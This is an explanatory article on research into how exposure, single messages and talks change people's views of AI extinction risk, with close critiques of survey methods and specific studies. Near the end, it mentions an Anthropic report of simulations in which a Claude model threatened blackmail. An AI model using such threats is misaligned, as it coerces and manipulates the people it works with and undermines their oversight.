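# Changing minds about AI risk: brief exposure compared with sustained conversation

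## What counts as changing someone's mind about AI risk?

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some people consider it one of the most serious problems in the world and others consider it science fiction, and people do move from one view to the other. Social psychologists and political scientists study how persuasion happens and whether it lasts. They have run many experiments on elections, prejudice and health but few on AI risk, and most of the AI risk experiments did not contact participants again.

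The best-known short form of the claim is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The Center, a non-profit, wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. The statement gives no probability or date, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 60% could both sign it.

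Its opponents object to different things. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, says he has no concerns about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He argues that today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity and that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and rejects only the prospect of extinction by 2030. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet and argue against treating it as something like a separate species.

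One expert can also agree with both camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. Since these shares total 120%, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views can be compatible, because a person can think the danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it. A survey with only one of the two questions would have placed these people on one side.

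### Five outcomes under one name

Studies of "views of AI risk" measure at least five things. Awareness is whether a person has heard the claim and knows roughly what it means. The risk estimate is the probability a person gives to extinction or permanent loss of control. Concern is how worried the person feels, usually on a scale from "not at all" to "very". Priority, which political scientists call salience, is how readily the issue comes to mind and how high the person ranks it against issues such as rent or hospitals. Action is what the person does about it, such as signing a petition, giving money or changing jobs.

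Marta, an imaginary pharmacist, has never given AI much thought. In January she hears a radio programme explain the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Her awareness has risen, since she could now repeat the argument to a friend, but she puts the chance at about 5%, roughly what she would have guessed before. In March she reads a careful article on how an AI system might come to pursue goals that nobody intended, and her estimate rises to 15%, although she feels no more worried. In June a film about a rogue machine makes her sleep badly for a week, but her estimate stays at 15%.

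By September an election campaign has put AI on the news every evening. When a pollster asks Marta which issues matter most, she ranks AI third, though in spring it would not have made her top ten. Her worry and her estimate of the risk have not changed. In November she signs a petition for a law on AI because her sister asks her to.

The estimate can also fall. If Marta spends ten hours arguing with an engineer and goes from 15% to 3%, the conversation has changed her mind more than the article did. The figures alone do not show which of her estimates was better informed.

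Real people can also change one attitude without changing related ones. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found this in survey experiments on members of the public and political elites, even among people whose opinions normally go together. An experiment that raises risk estimates is therefore weak evidence about votes or donations. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book talk separately how likely the disaster was and whether preventing it should be a priority. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people in the main analysis agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, yet 43% put the risk below 40%. So more than a third supported the priority while thinking the disaster less likely than not.

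The wording of the question also matters. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. A person who expects governments to step in might answer 50% to that question and 10% to the same question without the assumption, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

### Three approaches

Mere exposure means encountering something repeatedly with no argument for or against it, such as the words "AI extinction" in headlines, on a book cover or in a colleague's joke. A one-off message is a single article, video, argument or talk that the person takes in without replying. A sustained conversation is a two-way exchange lasting from about ten minutes to many hours. Deep canvassing is a kind of sustained conversation in which a canvasser listens without judgment and both sides share personal experience.

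| Approach | Length | Direction | Who does the talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Seconds at a time, many times over | One-way | Nobody makes a case; the topic just turns up |
| One-off message | Minutes to an hour or two, once | One-way | The writer or speaker |
| Sustained conversation | About ten minutes to many hours | Two-way | Both sides |

Length alone does not distinguish the three approaches. A two-hour documentary is a one-off message, while a twelve-minute talk on a doorstep is a conversation. The Harvard event lasted about an hour and included a moderated discussion and audience questions, but it was a one-off message for nearly everyone in the room because they only listened. The approaches also differ in more than one respect. Someone who talks with a canvasser for half an hour gets more time, information and attention than someone who reads a leaflet, so a simple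 comparison of the two cannot show which of these caused any difference in effect.

### What a good test needs

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people to estimate AI risk, then randomly assigns each person to read an article about AI risk or, in the control group, one about beekeeping. Both groups' initial estimates average 20%. Afterwards, the average is 28% among the AI readers and 22% among the beekeeping readers.

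The coin toss matters because people who choose their own reading differ from the start. At Harvard, where the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before anyone spoke. A control group is also needed because answers drift for reasons unrelated to the article, such as that day's news or the first survey setting people thinking. Here the drift was two points, so the article's effect is the remaining six.

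A before-and-after comparison alone would have attributed eight points to it. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so some of their average six-point rise may be this kind of drift. Bertoli formally analyzes the sources of bias in surveys that compare answers before and after an event, including panels, which interview the same people twice.

Suppose the researcher contacts everyone again after three months and finds the AI readers at 25% and the control group still at 22%, an effect of three points. The share retained is the later effect divided by the immediate one, here three over six, or 50%. This ratio is useful, but it doesn't show how large the remaining effect is. An approach that keeps 80% of a two-point effect leaves 1.6 points, while one that keeps 40% of a ten-point effect leaves four. The ratio also means very little when the immediate effect is tiny, because a one-point change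 can double it or reduce it to zero.

All of these figures are in percentage points, the units of a scale from 0 to 100. The AI readers' move from 20% to 28% is a rise of eight points, or 40 per cent of the starting figure, and a press release could truthfully use either number.

Many studies instead measure concern from 1 to 5 or agreement from 1 to 7. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, to get a standardised effect, or *d*. If risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the six-point effect gives a *d* of 0.3. So does a gain of 0.3 on a five-point concern scale with a standard deviation of 1. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means the average reader of the article scores higher than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% if the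 article had no effect. Because *d* depends on the spread, the same six-point effect would give a *d* of 0.6 in a like-minded audience whose estimates had a standard deviation of only 10 points.

Attrition, the loss of participants before a study or its follow-up ends, can create or inflate an effect. If 50 of 100 readers rose by ten points and the other 50 did not move, the average rise would be five. If 30 of the unmoved readers then skipped the follow-up because they found the subject tiresome, the average among the remaining 70 would be just over seven. At Harvard, about 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 across both. The main result therefore leaves out about half of the audience, and those who left early or skipped the second survey may well have been less impressed than the rest.

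A demand effect arises when participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. If ten people in a hundred guess that the study is meant to worry them and add 20 points to their estimates to please the researcher, the average rises by two points even though nobody has changed their mind. A control group does not remove this effect, because participants who read about beekeeping have no such reason to raise their estimates of AI risk. Anonymous answers help somewhat, as does a follow-up survey that appears unrelated to the first. Kestin and Soares polled anonymously, but they concede that people who had just heard a case for extinction risk from AI may still have felt social pressure to give higher numbers.

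### Why "are you more concerned now?" gives larger numbers

Pollsters often ask people directly whether something has changed their view, instead of interviewing them both before and after. In 2017, after several women accused the Alabama Senate candidate Roy Moore of sexual misconduct, 29% of voters in one poll said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, explain such answers as response substitution, in which people asked how their attitude changed report what their attitude is. On this reading, the 29% meant that they supported Moore anyway.

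Graham and Coppock tested the idea with lesser-known politicians. One was Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants were in a randomised experiment in which only half read about the accusation. Reading about it barely changed support among Democrats, who presumably would not have voted for Cornish anyway, but lowered support among Republicans by two points on a seven-point scale. Across ten such pieces of information and two parties, answers to the direct question were wrong about the direction of the effect in 12 of 20 comparisons.

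Some of those 20 effects were close to zero, where the direction is nearly a matter of chance, so the count of 12 is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. A second result is stronger evidence. When Graham and Coppock first let people state their level of support, the share who then reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. The *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* put the drop at 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, as one would expect if partisans had been using the question to show which side they were on.

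The same gap appears in questions about worry. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a randomised comparison after a new COVID-19 variant emerged. Of the people asked directly, 39% said they were more concerned because of the variant. Others rated their current concern and then the concern they would have felt had they not known about the variant, and 17% of them rated their current concern higher. SurveyMonkey had no experiment to check either number against, so the comparison shows only how much the wording matters. In a similar test with Republican primary voters, *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found that 43% of those asked directly said an indictment made them more likely to vote for Donald Trump. Those who gave two separate ratings put their chance of voting for him 1.6 points lower than it would have been without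 the indictment.

In a hypothetical talk on AI risk, 60 of the 100 listeners arrive worried, and the talk makes ten people more worried. If the organiser then asks "are you more concerned now?", those ten say yes, but so do perhaps 30 others who arrived worried and want to say so. The organiser reports 40%, where comparing answers from before and after the talk would have found 10%. The direct question also counts a listener whose estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 11% the same as one whose estimate rose from 10% to 50%.

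Asking people to rate two levels after the event reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the second rating is a guess. Graham and Coppock found that participants' guesses about their own reactions differed significantly from the experimental result in six of the 20 comparisons. People also tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so researchers who want to know what someone thought before a talk need to ask beforehand.

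## Does repeated exposure alone change attitudes?

Mere exposure to something often makes people like it more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Robert Zajonc ran the experiments that made it famous. Before that, the evidence was mostly correlational. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Zajonc asked 100 students to choose the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in all but 28 pairs they preferred the word that appeared more often in print. "Good", for example, appeared about five times as often as "bad". But people may like words because they see them often, or use words often because they like what the words stand for.

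Zajonc tested whether repeated exposure alone changes attitudes by controlling how often people saw something. In one experiment, 72 people read invented seven-letter words aloud from cards, about two seconds per card. Each person saw some words once and others two, five, ten or 25 times. Words that one person saw 25 times were never shown to another, so a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself. Zajonc then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, from 0 to 6, how good a meaning each one had. All 12 words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often.

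Practice at pronouncing the words might have explained this, so Zajonc switched to Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. The same pattern appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. It also appeared for nine of 12 yearbook photographs of male students, when he asked participants how much they thought they might like each man. But The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found no mere exposure effect for faces, perhaps because people hesitate to say they like or dislike a stranger on looks alone.

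Ratings in Zajonc's experiments rose with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to ten adds as much as going from ten to 100. Other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words, which Zajonc thought unsurprising because people had already seen those words so often. Under the logarithmic rule, going from one showing to ten shifts ratings about 230 times as much as going from 1,000 to 1,010. Anyone who follows the news has probably seen the word "AI" thousands of times, but may have come across the claim that AI could cause extinction only a few times.

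A 1989 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, usually considered moderate. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking rises with repetition and then falls. Zajonc's logarithmic curve flattens but never falls, so the 2017 result gives less reason to expect that more repetition always helps.

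### Why familiar things might seem likeable

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. A character that a person has seen before is easier to process, and the person mistakes the pleasant feeling of ease for a liking of the character. Zajonc himself proposed that new things make people and animals wary, and that the wariness fades when nothing bad follows. In an experiment with 14 people, he measured how much the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of arousal, changed when an invented word appeared. The reaction shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings.

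Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, propose that repeated exposure increases liking because a frequently shown item stands out from its competitors. They separately varied how often an item appeared and how often it appeared relative to the other items in the set. Relative frequency raised liking, while the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. Their comparison of older experiments is consistent with this. Characters shown nine times scored 0.77 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, but 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times. Those figures come from different experiments, so they are only suggestive. If this account is right, a headline about AI risk has less effect in a week when every other headline is also about AI.

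Mrkva and Van Boven also found that repeated items produced more extreme ratings and stronger emotions. Greater extremity and greater liking both raise ratings of something neutral or pleasant. For something unpleasant, extremity lowers ratings while liking raises them, which would explain why experiments find weaker gains for negative items.

Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, tested disliked items more directly. They showed 96 students photographs of 12 men, each up to 25 times. Half heard that the men were famous scholars and scientists, and the other half heard that the men had committed serious crimes. Some heard this only once, at the start. Others also heard a specific field or crime, such as botany or arson, every time a photograph appeared.

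The supposed criminals began with lower ratings, but repeated showings still raised those ratings when the students had heard about the crimes only at the start. When every showing was paired with a crime, the overall ratings barely changed, and the ratings for goodness and honesty fell.

The phrase "AI extinction" is closer to a photograph paired with a description of a crime, because every repetition brings the bad news with it. Liking is also an odd thing to measure here, since people can think human extinction is possible without liking the idea, and can grow fond of a phrase without changing their estimate of the risk.

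### Repeated statements seem truer

A separate line of research measures belief. It has found an illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis put the size of the effect at *d* = 0.53. Fluency is again the leading explanation. A true statement tends to turn up more often than any particular false one, so people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth.

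Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the effect over a month in 567 British adults. Participants read 64 statements of little-known trivia, such as what the area between the eyebrows is called, and sorted them by topic. They then rated the truth of a mix of these and new statements from 1 to 7, immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Each round of ratings used different statements.

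| Time since reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% |

After a month, the gap was still statistically detectable but had shrunk by about four-fifths. The 2010 meta-analysis found no relation between delay and the size of the effect, but it mostly compared different experiments with different people and materials. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people four times with one procedure, so their estimate of the fading is more convincing.

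Henderson and colleagues' participants read each statement only once before the ratings. Hassan and Barber showed statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked for truth ratings a week later. Belief rose logarithmically with repetition, and the biggest single gain came from the second showing. In the nine-showing experiment, with 51 people, repeated statements scored 0.73 points above new ones on a six-point scale. That is well above the 0.27 that Henderson and colleagues found at one week, so the effect of several showings may well last better than the effect of one, although the samples and procedures differ too much to be sure.

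Trivia is an easy case because people care little about being wrong on it. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) chose a subject on which people already had views. They showed people who accepted climate science a set of claims, waited 15 minutes, and asked how true those claims and some new ones were. Claims that fitted climate scepticism gained about half a point on a six-point scale after being shown once. Participants still rated repeated sceptical claims below new claims that fitted climate science, so repetition did not reverse their overall view. The experiment does not show whether the shift would have lasted until the next day.

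Repeating a statement does not always make it seem truer. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, asked participants to decide whether each statement was a fact or an opinion before rating its truth. Repetition did not raise the ratings of statements that people had classed as opinions. When other participants sorted the statements by topic instead, repetition raised the ratings of even the opinions. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, report something similar for advertising claims, which seemed truer when repeated unless people were concentrating on accuracy.

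It can be reasonable to believe a statement more when it is repeated. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which doing so makes beliefs more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth and only sometimes makes mistakes. When such a source repeats a statement, that is evidence that the first statement was not a mistake. The argument is weaker when ten newspapers print the same open letter, because the ten reports are not ten independent judgments.

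### Repeated arguments can irritate

Unlike a statement in a list of trivia, an argument has an obvious purpose. In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty found that agreement with a repeated argument can rise at first and then give way to irritation. Advertisers call the later stage wear-out.

In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe, participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. The analysis suggested that repetition by itself made the claim seem truer. But readers who met the claim more often were also more likely to see an attempt to persuade them, which made them resist it. The total effect of repetition therefore depends on how visible the persuader is. Seven mentions spread across unrelated places over a month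 may not look like a campaign, as seven mentions in one interview do.

### What repetition could do to "AI could cause extinction"

No experiment appears to have varied how many times people see a claim about AI risk and then asked for their risk estimates. Related research supports at least three different predictions about the effect of repetition.

Repetition could make the claim seem truer. It is phrased as a fact, many people are unsure about it, and the climate experiments suggest that repetition affects doubters too. The Center for AI Safety's sentence instead says what "should" be a global priority. Riesthuis and Woods used "should" as one of their markers of opinion, so readers may be more likely to see that sentence as someone's view and not find it truer when it is repeated.

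Repetition might make people believe the claim more without making them think the risk is any likelier, because the claim is only about what "could" happen. Suppose Marta, the imaginary pharmacist, sees the claim in a dozen headlines, and her rating of its truth rises from 4.1 to 4.8 out of 7. She may still put the chance at 5%, which is enough to make "could" true. An experimenter who recorded only the truth rating would report a change of mind, even though Marta's estimate of the probability had stayed the same.

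The claim could also come to seem ordinary. Zajonc's skin measurements suggest that arousal from a new stimulus fades within a few showings, although he used meaningless words, not forecasts of disaster. A person might believe the claim slightly more and worry about it less. Or the claim could annoy people who recognise a campaign behind it, as in the microcredit experiment. To tell these outcomes apart, an experiment would need to measure belief, probability and concern separately. It would also need to wait at least a month before measuring them, given how quickly the trivia effect faded.

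### Using AI is not exposure to the risk

People who use a chatbot every day are repeatedly exposed to a product that writes emails and suggests recipes. The mere exposure effect predicts, at most, that they will grow to like that product. It does not predict how they will view the risk from much more capable future systems, which they have not encountered. A user might conclude that such a helpful tool is unlikely to be dangerous, or might notice how quickly it improves and become more worried.

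No study in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked both AI use and estimates of extinction risk in the same people over time. The available surveys cover jobs, privacy or AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that concern had kept rising among young adults too. Many more people came into contact with AI products over those years, and this evidently did not reassure the public as a whole. But the news about AI also changed, so the trend does not show the effect of use alone.

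Studies comparing users with non-users have had conflicting results. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had negative opinions of generative AI's abilities and impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive. Only 6.5% of the sample were non-users. People who dislike AI also presumably avoid it, so their opinions may have determined whether they used it.

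In most of its surveys from 2023 to 2026, the polling firm Gallup found that workers who used AI several times a week or more were over twice as likely as other workers to report acute concern about losing their jobs to it. The Phoenix Center, a US policy research group, found in Pew's data that heavy users more readily turned a general concern about AI into worry about their own work. The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* found instead that non-users were 18 percentage points more likely to see AI as a threat to their own careers. The surveys used different questions, and each compares people who had chosen how much AI to use.

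Studies that question the same people twice avoid some of this problem. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at a US state transport department before and after a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Worries about accuracy and privacy fell, while those about skills and working practices rose. The share with no concerns rose from 16% to 38% among staff whose adoption of the tool held steady or improved, and from 29% to 43% among the rest. Hands-on use seems to have replaced some concerns with others, and removed them altogether for a fair number of people.

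*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9, while both positive and negative attitudes to AI declined. This is closer to indifference than to the growing affection that mere exposure would predict, and it fits the idea that a familiar technology comes to seem ordinary. But the participants also lived through a year of news about AI, which may have affected their attitudes. The study measured attitudes to AI in general, so it cannot show whether anyone's estimate of extinction risk changed.

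## What does one article, argument or talk do to views of AI risk?

Unlike a repeated phrase, an article or a talk gives reasons, so it could change a person's estimate of AI risk as well as make the subject familiar. Researchers have tested this with news stories, short written arguments, an evening event at Harvard and packets of reading. They measured people's views soon afterwards, usually within minutes. The most striking figures come from the studies with the weakest designs.

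### Asking readers if they feel more concerned

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly gave each of 100 people in the United States one of four texts. One reported experts' warnings, another explained why an AI system might take its goals too literally, a third offered an analogy for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21% who said they were much more concerned.

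Wilson did not ask how concerned people were before they read, and had no control group that read an unrelated text. The 79% therefore depends on the kind of direct question that Graham and Coppock showed to be unreliable. Twenty of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had listened to Wilson talk about AI risk for months and may have wanted to be encouraging. The other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

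Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 and interprets it as a moderate effect on concern, but that figure compares the four texts with one another. If all four had alarmed every reader equally, *f* would have been zero. The differences between the texts could easily be luck, because gaps that large would appear about 18% of the time if the texts were equally effective. The story about gradual loss of control did best, but only 25 people read it.

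### Before and after a news item

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to humanity, ran ten surveys, each testing a news article or video about AI risk on 50 American or Dutch adults. Before and after reading or watching it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

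The study had no control group, so some of the 6.8 points may be drift. A demand effect is also likely, because people who answer the same question twice within minutes, with a video about extinction in between, will almost certainly realize what the survey is about.

The Observatory also asked people, before and after, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up, and on average 40% did. It counted those who moved AI down as showing no effect. People often answer slightly differently the second time for no particular reason, so this scoring counts random upward moves as successes without subtracting the downward ones.

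In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, assigning 50 people to each item. It also added a rating of concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Rise in average risk estimate (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
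| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The table only partly supports this conclusion. The Fox News video raised risk estimates as much as *The Economist* did. Of the two *Time* articles, the one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raised risk estimates almost three times as much as the other, though both raised concern by the same amount.

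A few people can also account for most of the change in a group's average. If five people in a group of 50 raise their estimates by 80 points and the other 45 do not change theirs, the average rises by eight points. The Observatory suspected something like this for the CNN and Fox News items, where the median (the middle person's estimate) changed less than it did for the other items.

The most dramatic-sounding figure from these studies is the Observatory's report of 178% growth in the share of people who named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. It doesn't measure the effect of the articles, because the Observatory collected these answers before showing anyone a news item. The share was 6.9% in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. Since 12.3 is 178% *of* 6.9, the rise was 78%, or 5.4 percentage points. The Observatory surveyed different people in each round, and only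 the first round included Dutch participants.

The share of respondents who listed AI as an existential risk had roughly doubled by a later round with 300 people, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The increase is probably too large to be sampling luck, and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an obvious explanation. The Observatory counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share measures awareness, so someone who lists AI third may still think the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny.

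### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 presented a longer message to a more interested audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments, such as the claim that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Soares wrote the book with Yudkowsky and was also an author of the study that measured the talk's effect.

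Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate of AI risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their estimates. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised them and six lowered them.

The average is a better guide than the median, which Kestin and Soares report rose much more, from 50% to 70%. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The recorded median would therefore have jumped 20 points even if the middle person in the audience had only gone from 59% to 61%. The average also depends on these midpoints.

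The change differed a lot with how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The comparison between newcomers and experts rests on few people. Nine newcomers moved up, and 20% of the ten experts is two people. Still, it makes sense that newcomers would move most, since people who know an argument have already reacted to it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments.

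Another problem with the table is that Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone surprised by an hour of argument may decide they knew very little before, while someone who heard nothing new may say they already knew a great deal. That would produce some of the pattern even if both knew the same amount beforehand.

People also became more confident in their estimates, and newcomers gained the most, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. They may be right, but people can also become more confident from hearing one side argued well.

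### Ten arguments and a decoy

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again.

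In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. The average rise was 1.3 points. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 14, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates.

Ten of the eleven arguments were real arguments for AI risk, and the eleventh was a decoy. AI Impacts also introduced the decoy as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates, and readers found eight of them less compelling than the decoy. Some people presumably raise their estimates just because a researcher has told them that an argument supports a higher one, or because they can't remember their first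 answer. Without a decoy, those changes would look like persuasion.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so it was sensible for many of them to lower their estimates. The argument may have succeeded in informing people even though it failed to raise their estimates.

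The way people entered their estimates also affected the results. AI Impacts gave some people a text box, some a slider and some buttons showing ranges. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People with sliders changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice.

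In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their risk estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 80. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose slightly overall. Participants were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments, so other differences between the polls could have contributed. Still, the results suggest that a short text presenting both sides can lower risk estimates, even among people who call the argument fairly compelling.

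The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, and estimates still rose. Soares could answer each objection there, while readers in the poll saw the objections last, with no reply. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested testing a version in which a response follows each counterargument.

### Experts who read a safety argument

In one study, Field tested whether a single reading changes the views of people who work on AI. The 111 experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field then randomly assigned each expert one of four readings and asked them to rate the statements again. Three of the readings warned about technology: a passage by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article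 on preventing the malicious use of AI, did not mention extinction and served as the comparison.

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Some comments help explain why the change was small. One expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, arguing that trends need not continue.

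The study was too small to rule out much. Only 87 experts reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. A comparison of two groups of 22 detects a standardised effect of 0.5 less than half the time.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less concerned, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, a good introduction should have made these experts more concerned, though a passage that takes under five minutes to read may be too short to test this. Some experts may also know less about the research because they were already sceptical and chose not to read it.

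### Longer reading with a comparison group

Stronger evidence that a text can change the public's views comes from an experiment on a different question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "thinking", changes what people believe about it. The researchers randomly gave 900 Americans without a computer science background one of five reading packets, each seven or eight pages long, and analyzed 815 after excluding those who failed a reading test. Human-like language made little or no difference to participants' beliefs about AI.

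Four of the packets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", tested whether reading could change views at all. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its Claude model threatened blackmail. The 97 people who read it came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. Hou and colleagues calculate that the data are about 147,000 times more likely if the reading changed this opinion than if it did not.

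They tested the Doomsday packet only by comparing its readers before and after. But they also publish the averages for the neutral packets, which can stand in for a control group:

| Change on a five-point scale | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

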